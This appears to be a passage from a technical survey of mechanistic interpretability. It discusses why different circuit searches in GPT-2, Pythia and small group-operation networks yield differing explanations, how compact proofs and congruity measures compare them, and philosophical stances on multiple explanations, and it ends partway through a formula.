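Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task but are as different as possible. The task was indirect object identification, which requires choosing between two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in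 every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But their deletion results do not fit simple redundancy, in which each circuit would keep working without the other, as each half of the XOR network does. When they deleted the first circuit from the full model, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. A search that may switch off any connection can also find a circuit that works only because other connections are off.

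The same study shows that deleting connections one at a time can miss important ones. A chain of three connections, running from the input through one MLP block and one attention head to the output, chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%.

### Different circuits with a shared core

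Two circuits with different connections might still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

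The models initially seemed to treat rare and common words differently. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Circuits for rarer words were also bigger in the four larger models.

But the connections found in only one band helped nearly as much on the other bands. Makou and colleagues began with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three conditions were enough to nearly match the accuracy of the full circuits.

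Repeated searches within a single band showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit performed about equally well on the examples used to find the others.

Circuits transferred less evenly between word-frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, but circuits for more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

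In the four larger models, when activations were swapped between bands, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This is weak evidence of how each model found the word to be copied, because the swaps worked best late in the model, where the activations may already contain that word.

To check whether these tests could detect two different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the trained networks, separate deletion experiments confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21% and their accuracy fell from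 nearly 100% to 58% when they were tested on the other rule. The tests can therefore detect a clear difference, although pretrained models may contain subtler ones.

A common way of measuring accuracy would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep active all the outgoing connections of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. By that measure, the connections common to all five conditions scored between 51% and 99%, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 62% when only the selected connections stayed active. The difference was largest in the biggest model, at 85 percentage points. Because the looser measure includes connections that the search rejected, two circuits with different connections from the same components become identical under it.

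Makou and colleagues are cautious about why the circuits vary. Their results show that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job, but not that the models run several independent pathways, as the XOR network does.

Other differences between circuits do seem to reflect different mechanisms, so a model may use several mechanisms for what people define as one behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for one variant of a task often fail on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for a task that links entities with their attributes overlapped by 60% to 76% when the relevant positions were next to each other, but by only 41% when they were furthest apart. Performance on the other variant declined in the same way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also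 find that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits.

### Seven choices and one regulatory statement

The choice of circuit would matter in practice if companies had to report it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes a description of each system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who based this description on circuits would write the same thing.

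Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task of choosing between two names, and varied seven choices for which published methods offer several reasonable options:

- what the search tries to preserve
- how it removes a connection
- how it alters the prompts used for comparison
- how it measures performance
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

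Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule classified each circuit by which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and by whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The commonest statement, that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of them. The next commonest, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers. Standardising any one choice helped only a little:

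| What all analyses have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Way of removing connections | 70.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row shows that much depends on circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a small circuit could be part of a large one even if the two led to opposite statements about layers. Size also affects the overlap, which was only 4% for the median pair. Nearly a fifth of all pairs combined a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000, and such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

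Even so, analyses that produced circuits of the same size disagreed about the dominant layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but not enough to expect a second analyst to reach the same conclusion.

### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues found that different circuits could replace one another, but Mahale found the opposite. Mahale used *Cohen's kappa* to compare which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and across all circuits it was 0.015.

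Much of the difference comes from which circuits the studies compared. Makou and colleagues changed the words and resampled the examples, but kept the same search procedure and threshold for each model. In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale changed the search procedure and kept circuits that hardly do the task. A third of the analyses produced circuits with ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely above chance. Circuits this inaccurate are not rival explanations of how GPT-2 does the task.

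That doesn't fully explain Mahale's result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which circuits were right about 95% of the time. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts. The highest agreement Mahale observed was 92%, only slightly more than that. The choice of measure matters here because two such circuits would be equally good by average accuracy, the measure behind most of Makou and colleagues' tests, even though their errors are unrelated.

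Makou and colleagues also compared their circuits prompt by prompt. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. But these circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Circuits that perform well may therefore fail on different prompts.

Two circuits that make unrelated errors may still use the same mechanism. They could share the parts responsible for most of the behaviour and differ in minor connections that affect only the hardest prompts. The core that Makou and colleagues found suggests that this happens in the copying task. Mahale didn't look for a shared core among the accurate circuits, so the same may be true of GPT-2.

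The search procedure also strongly influences which circuit researchers find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two procedures on five language models and six tasks. Measured by components, the circuits that different procedures found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while those that one of the procedures found for different tasks overlapped by 56%. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit is a product of the estimation method as well as the model.

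How much circuits overlap also depends on the standard they have to meet. Chen and colleagues ran the same search procedure with two different goals. When the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, any two circuits overlapped by at least 34%. When it only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Makou and colleagues used the stricter goal, which may be another reason their circuits had more in common.

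### Alternatives when the model is unsure

The number of alternative circuits can also vary between questions. The company Goodfire changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many units must be removed to make such a change, and whether removing other units would work as well.

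Yavuz used smaller models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) and questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from asking only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step ("Simba" in this example). Replacing 12 random units never had this effect.

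With 12 units, there are only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight units. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first-step answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases when this margin was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data and presents the finding as exploratory.

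Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. The units' effects were roughly additive. Suppose 12 units each reduce the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four units change the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7, changing the answer takes eight units, and 12 units are too few for two separate sets of eight. The number of separate sets therefore depends on the margin, even though the units do the same thing in both cases.

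A group of units can also contain many subsets that each produce much of its effect, even if the group carries no information specific to the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found 12 units that affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. For eight of ten questions, separate subsets of the 12 could each produce at least half of the reduction. But replacing the units' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The margin depended on these activations, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about which city was the right answer.

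## When two explanations describe the same mechanism

Any count of explanations depends on a rule for when two of them are the same. Suppose two people add 36 and 59 by carrying, but one writes down the carried 1 and the other remembers it. A rule that compares every detail treats these as two methods. It would also give nearly every network its own explanation, because two training runs almost never end with identical weights. A rule that compares only answers is too loose, because it treats carrying as the same method as looking up 95 in a table.

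Sun and Toneva (2026) prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that someone has to choose a level of description between these extremes. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and the description "takes the input and produces the right output" fits both. A third network can run the two side by side and average their outputs, and each original mechanism is a valid simplification of it. If two explanations counted as the same whenever they matched at some level, all networks that compute the same function would have the same explanation.

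The choice of level caused a real dispute about networks that combine permutations.

### Matrices and cosets

A *permutation* rearranges a fixed number of objects. Doing one permutation after another produces a third, and a network can learn this operation from examples. Given two permutations, x and y, it has to identify x ⋆ y, the result of doing y and then x. Two teams trained the same kind of one-hidden-layer network on the 120 permutations of five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts permutations into cosets, the counterpart of the sets of numbers with equal remainders in modular addition.

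Both ideas are easier to see with three objects at the corners of a triangle centred on the origin, with the top corner at (0, 1), the left at (−0.87, −0.5) and the right at (0.87, −0.5). Each of the six permutations of the objects is then a movement of the triangle: leaving it in place, rotating it a third of a turn in either direction, or one of three flips that each swap two corners. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one movement after the other. An assignment of matrices with this property is a *matrix representation*.

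A *subgroup* is a set of permutations that is complete in itself, so that combining any two of its members or undoing one never leads outside the set. Leaving everything in place and swapping left and right form a subgroup, because both keep the top corner where it is. Doing some fixed permutation before each member of a subgroup, or after each member, gives a coset. In this example, doing it before gives three cosets, and the permutations in each coset all move the same corner to the top:

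| Permutation | Rows of its matrix | Corner it moves to the top | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | top | 0 |
| Swap left and right | (−1, 0) and (0, 1) | top | 0 |
| Turn clockwise | (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5) | left | −1 |
| Swap top and left | (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5) | left | −1 |
| Turn anticlockwise | (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5) | right | 1 |
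| Swap top and right | (0.5, 0.87) and (0.87, −0.5) | right | 1 |

The last column gives weights that one hidden unit might have for the six permutations. Someone looking for matrices would notice that each weight is 1.15 times the first number in the second row of the permutation's matrix, while someone looking for cosets would notice that permutations that move the same corner to the top have the same weight.

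### What each team found

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm with three steps. The network converts x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), then multiplies them to get ρ(x ⋆ y). For each candidate answer z, it multiplies ρ(x ⋆ y) by the matrix that undoes z and adds up the numbers on the product's diagonal, a total called the *trace*. If z is right, the product is the matrix that leaves everything in place, which has the largest trace. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for that matrix, 0 for a swap and −1 for a turn. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

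Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two *irreducible* representations, the building blocks of all other representations. One is a single number that indicates whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for nearly all the variance in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The researchers could also recover the product's matrix almost exactly from the hidden units. Removing the 4 × 4 part of that matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

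But the explanation of how ReLUs could multiply covered only the one-number representation. In the units that used the 4 × 4 matrices, the product accounted for 11% of the variance in the activations, while the two separate inputs accounted for 77%. As in the original study of the Clock, the unexplained step was the one that would have distinguished this algorithm from others.

Stander and colleagues studied 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. Each hidden unit adds a number for x to a number for y before applying the ReLU. In almost every unit, these numbers were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup, as in one example with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two numbers cancel whenever x ⋆ y moves a particular object to a particular place, so an active unit is evidence that x ⋆ y does not make that move. Five objects and five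 places give 25 possible moves, and knowing which of them x ⋆ y makes is enough to identify the permutation. When the researchers deleted the units that showed no concentration on cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

They also looked for the matrices, and found only the representation that distinguishes even permutations from odd ones. They argued that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because the permutations of five objects have 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations.

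### Weights that fit both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that the two teams had described different properties of the same weights. A hidden unit's weight for the first permutation has the form

bᵀρ(x)a,

where a and b are vectors. The matrix ρ(x) moves a to a new position, and bᵀ measures how far the result lies along b. In the triangle example, a is (1.15, 0) and b is the top corner, (0, 1). Multiplied out, the formula is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as the matrix account requires.

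It also fits the coset account. Moving a by ρ(x) and measuring along the top corner gives the same number as leaving a in place and measuring along the corner that x moves to the top. The weight therefore depends only on that corner. This works because b is a corner and permutations only rearrange the corners. For most other choices of b, all six weights would differ from one another.

Wu and colleagues define a *ρ-set* as a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, such as the three corners. They prove that a list of weights exactly fits both descriptions if and only if it has the form above and b comes from a ρ-set small enough that some permutations leave b in place.

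Neither description is enough by itself. The trace is a sum of matrix entries, but it is not constant on cosets, because only one permutation of the triangle has a trace of 2. A weight that is 1 for permutations that keep the top corner in place and 0 for the rest is constant on cosets, but it equals one third plus two thirds of a matrix entry, and the constant one third belongs to a different irreducible representation.

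### How the units work together

Both teams had overlooked the ρ-sets, which also explain how the units combine. Each unit has a pair of corners, b and b′, and computes

ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

The first term depends on which corner x moves to b, and the second on where y moves b′. If these are the same corner, then doing y and then x moves b′ to b, and the two terms cancel. An active unit is therefore evidence that the right answer does not move b′ to b. The unit's output weight for a candidate z is −bᵀρ(z)b′, which lowers the score of candidates that do move b′ to b and raises the others. Adding up all pairs of corners, with the same a in every unit, gives the circuit:

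score of z = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

The triangle has nine pairs of corners. With the vector a used above, the right answer scores 2, two of the wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. These scores are the same for all 36 combinations of x and y because the formula depends only on what is left of z after undoing x and y.

With five objects, the smallest ρ-set for the 4 × 4 matrices is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which gives 25 pairs. The permutations of five objects have a second irreducible representation by 4 × 4 matrices, but its smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so a full circuit needs 100 pairs. This difference explains why networks in the first study learned the second representation less often, even though Chughtai and colleagues had expected matrix size to determine how hard a representation is to learn. The representation by 6 × 6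 matrices needs 20 vectors, and none of the 50 networks in the first study learned it.

Later theory supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads each unit to use a single irreducible representation, with weights built from one pair of vectors, as in bᵀρ(x)a. The proof assumes that units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and that training covers every pair of inputs. For permutations of five objects, it describes units one at a time, so it does not explain why the vectors in different units form a ρ-set.

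### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A formula can fit a network's weights closely and still leave out something the network depends on. Wu and colleagues tested for this with *compact proofs*, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024 for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The explanation has to yield a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it would take to run the network on every input, which for five objects means 14,400 pairs.

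The calculation has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the circuit exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats the best wrong one. The margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough. For the triangle, it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
3. Use the weights of both networks to calculate, for each pair of inputs, the most by which the real network could fall short of this margin.
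4. Count the pairs for which the possible shortfall is smaller than the margin. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. If the idealised network is unlike the real one, the possible shortfall in step 3 is large, so the guaranteed accuracy drops, often to 0%. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy is *vacuous* because it is true of any network.

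Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Those times do not include finding the ρ-sets.

For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many did not follow the circuit. In some, the vector a varied from unit to unit, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of corners were missing. Altogether, 45 of the 100 networks had one of these faults. The guarantee for the other 55 averaged 91.7%.

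Yet all 100 networks fit both of the earlier descriptions. Anyone who described single units by their matrices or cosets would have concluded that the networks share one mechanism, but only about half do at the finer level of the ρ-set circuit. That share was similar for permutations of four objects, where 48% of networks had a fault, and much lower for the even permutations of five objects, where 78% had one.

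The earlier explanations yielded no guarantee above 0%, partly because they leave much unspecified. For example, many different weights are constant on the same cosets, and a proof has to hold for the worst of them. Wu and colleagues describe a calculation only for the coset explanation, and it gave 0% for every network.

A guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false. The coset account correctly describes the units, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of calculating a guarantee from it may have been needlessly pessimistic. A high guarantee is much more informative, because the real network has to stay close to the idealised one. But another description of the same weights might support an equally good guarantee. A guarantee also covers only the property it was calculated for. Wu and colleagues got no meaningful result when they tried to bound the loss, which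 also reflects the network's confidence.

### Interventions that fit too many accounts

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with interventions. Swapping the weights for the first and second inputs reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced it to 0%, while reversing both sets left it at 100%. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which they considered a strange result that the matrix account did not predict.

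Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has no useful subgroups, so these networks can't be using cosets. The results went in the same direction. Exchanging the weights reduced accuracy to 4%, reversing one sign reduced it to 0%, reversing both signs left it at 99.7%, and using the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

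The last result occurs because ReLU(t) is t/2 plus |t|/2, and in the ρ-set circuit the t/2 terms cancel when all the units are added up. Replacing ReLU(t) with |t| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. The results of the interventions give the coset account little support, although different results could have counted against it.

### Later uses of compact proofs

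Compact proofs have so far worked only for small networks with simple tasks. Yip and colleagues used a similar approach for modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each task.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a way to automate this for language models. A *crosscoder* is a variant of a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the features through the network, and at each layer the possible error is at most

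(a constant for that layer) × (the error so far) + (the new error at that layer).

These errors grow too large to give a useful guarantee about the whole of a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, but the bounds for single MLP layers are non-vacuous.

The calculation was still useful for training the crosscoder. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same unit, so the researchers penalised this during training. They then kept only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer. This preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty, and 10% without one.

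Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) look for a general standard without requiring a guarantee. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, they propose judging explanations by their faithfulness and complexity, and searching for simpler ways to divide up a model without changing its function.

### Same implementations, same explanation

Using compact proofs to compare two networks requires an explanation to start from. Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation that nobody has found yet. They call a network an *implementation* of an explanation if the explanation correctly describes the network at the chosen level. Two explanations are equivalent if every implementation of one also implements the other.

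By this rule, the matrix and coset descriptions of a unit's weights are not equivalent, even though all 100 trained networks fit both. Someone could build a unit that training did not produce and that fits only one of them. A unit whose weights are traces would fit only the matrix description, and one with a constant added would fit only the coset description.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Their algorithm compares two networks, A and B, as follows:

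1. Find parts of A that do not matter for the task, and change them to make variants of A. These should all have the same explanation. Do the same for B.
2. Pick two variants of A and one of B, run all three on the same inputs, and record their activations.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in whichever direction works worse.
4. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the second variant of A as it is to the variant of B, and 0 otherwise.
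5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with A and B exchanged, and add the two scores.
6. Do this n times. If s is the total, the *congruity* of the two networks is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B work differently, each variant should always be closer to variants from its own network, so every round scores 2 and the congruity is 0. If they share an explanation, the variant from the other network should be closer about half the time, so the average round scores 1 and the congruity is 1. Over 100 rounds, a total score of 190 gives a congruity of 0.1, and a total of 110 gives 0.9.

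Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then make different checks, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. They trained 100 transformers of different sizes to follow each algorithm, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

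Networks that followed the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between the two families. The 0.43 again reflects the choice of level of description, since the four sorting algorithms count as one method if only the sorting matters and as four if the later check matters too.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second test used indirect object identification, a task in which the model chooses which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium solve it one way and that Pythia models of different sizes solve it another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuits with the same heads' outputs on another prompt. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

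This agrees with the circuit studies, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the model family. Models in one family also share training data and general design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two Pythia models were also each unexpectedly close to one of the GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word of ordinary text with how it names parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 over all words, higher than the average within the sorting family, even though these are two different tasks. It was higher still for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which fits the researchers' expectation that these depend mostly on grammar. Differences within one experiment may therefore be meaningful, but scores from different experiments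 can't be compared directly.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The algorithm relies on linear similarity, so it could classify two Othello networks as different merely because one stored the colour of each disc and the other stored whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", along with whose turn it was. Sun and Toneva note that their framework allows more flexible measures of similarity. But a measure that is too flexible would make different mechanisms look alike, as unrestricted alignment maps do.

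Different mechanisms can also be mistaken for the same one, because networks with similar activations may process them differently. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two explanations is at most the sum of the distance between the networks' activations, the spread among the implementations of each explanation, and some error terms. Broader explanations have more varied implementations, so a small distance between activations guarantees less about how close the explanations are.

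The first step matters most because the parts that researchers change determine which networks count as implementations. Sun and Toneva accept that this choice sets the level of the comparison and say that little research exists on how to make it. For language models, the choice depends on a circuit search, and different searches can select very different parts of the same model. Separately discovered Pythia circuits can often substitute for each other, which suggests that some of those differences do not matter, but the algorithm cannot identify which ones.

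## What to conclude when several explanations fit

If two explanations turn out to describe the same mechanism, researchers don't have to choose between them. The harder case is when two explanations disagree but both have passed every test so far. Interpretability researchers tend to assume that a single explanation exists, and this assumption may be right. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want one coherent story and a definite answer, which may be part of why researchers assume this. Researchers can tighten their tests until one explanation remains, ask only that an explanation be useful, or report what the remaining explanations have in common.

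### One mechanism, stricter tests

A realist holds that a trained network runs one mechanism, so when several explanations fit, the tests are too weak to tell which is correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends this view in detail. It argues that a network that performs well on new inputs has learned some of the structure in its training data, so its internal steps are an explanation of its outputs that researchers can extract. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. A lookup table for sums could be behaviourally faithful to a network that combines rough size with last digit, but not explanatorily faithful.

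Realists can also borrow Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Similarly, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations layer after layer is unlikely to do so by luck. This is a reason to prefer explanations that predict well, but it doesn't help when several predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations of a single small circuit that all matched its activations at every step.

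According to the paper, the best explanation also depends on how precise it has to be, what people want to use it for, and which theoretical assumptions they start from. A network can therefore have a single mechanism in full detail but no single best simplified description.

Tightening the tests by preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different account just because it uses one more unit. Simplicity also doesn't favor either half of the four-unit XOR network, because each half uses two hidden units.

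It is more promising to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues take this idea from the theory of causal abstraction, which in its full form requires the high-level description to cover every state of the network. Under this requirement, the two rival halves of the XOR network would become parts of one larger explanation, but this would not settle what unit h₁ stands for.

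Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as Vilas and colleagues proposed in 2024, drawing on cognitive neuroscience. This works best when the tests have different weaknesses. For example, the false carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly passed swap tests, but deleting it hardly affected the model's sums. Compact proofs are an even stricter requirement, where they are practical. None of these requirements guarantees that exactly one explanation will pass, but each can rule out some that should fail.

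### Prediction and control

Pragmatists ask what an explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict a model's mistakes or change its behaviour may not care which of two explanations is true if both let her do so. Méloux and colleagues see this attitude in the dispute over dormant pathways, where part of the reply to Makelov and colleagues was that swaps along a single direction still predict and control the output. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the explanation's purpose resolves the dispute.

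Comparing explanations by their usefulness resolves only part of the problem, because two that are equally useful on the tested inputs may not be equally useful on others. For instance, a table of sums below 100 doesn't help with larger sums. Some of the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on a random network scored 100% on the names used in training but failed on new ones.

A pragmatist can correctly reply that these are failures of prediction, which wider testing would expose without appeal to a true mechanism. But nobody can test a language model on every text, so anyone who relies on an explanation needs some reason to expect it to hold on untested text. Knowing the steps the model follows can provide that reason. For example, Wen and colleagues' account of addition in Qwen3-4B correctly implied where the model's mistakes would cluster.

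How much the pragmatist's answer concedes therefore depends on what the engineer wants to do. A tested intervention may be enough to steer a model on familiar kinds of prompt. But an engineer who wants to predict how the model will behave in circumstances unlike the tests has much the same reason as the realist to care which explanation is right.

### What the surviving explanations share

Pluralists accept that several explanations may remain. In the philosophy of science, this is often because the explanations answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found cannot be reconciled like this, but a pluralist can still report only what all the surviving explanations agree on. Similarly, someone who has weighed a cat and a basket together can report their total weight without claiming to know how much each weighs.

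Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers to look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions. If the individual features of a sparse autoencoder change with the random seed but the subspace they occupy does not, it is better to report the subspace. Likewise, if two analysts find circuits that would lead to different regulatory statements, they could file only what every acceptable circuit supports.

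The weakness of this approach is that the shared part depends on which explanations are on the list. Adding a poor explanation can remove a true statement from the shared part, and overlooking a good one can leave a false statement in it. The shared part may also be nearly empty. If the remaining explanations share only the claim that the network adds, reporting it tells readers nothing they couldn't learn from the network's outputs.

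### Two descriptions of a spring

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention, describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions. Both can describe, for example, a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point.

The Lagrangian version uses the weight's position and its velocity v. It defines

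L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and looks at whole paths through time. The weight follows a path for which small changes make no first-order difference to the total of L. The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p, defines

H = p²/2m + ½kx²,

and moves forward from moment to moment: x changes at the rate p/m, and p changes at the rate −kx. Both versions imply that mass times acceleration equals −kx, so no measurement of the spring could favour either.

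Philosophers call it *contrastive underdetermination* when the evidence does not decide between rival theories. Many physicists would say that two theories are not really rivals if each can be derived from the other. Some explanations of networks are related in this way. For example, two formulas for XOR may use the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged, and we lose nothing by accepting both.

Other explanations differ in ways an experiment could test, as the two rules for the last step of an XOR circuit did. Before accepting several explanations as equally good, it is worth checking whether any available experiment could distinguish between them.

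### The price of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) develops a theory of which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials it takes. The theory covers claims such as "swapping these attention heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time". A *certificate* is a rule for deciding after each trial whether to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

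Everything then depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. Let P_a be the probabilities of the possible outcomes of experiment a under the actual mechanism, and P′_a the probabilities under a mechanism that falsifies the claim. The *information distance* is

D* = max over w of [ min over falsifying mechanisms of Σ w_a · KL(P_a, P′_a) ],

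where w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one outcome raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the actual mechanism. The formula therefore gives the evidence per trial against the hardest rival, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best possible way.

If D* is greater than zero, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

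log(1/α) / D*

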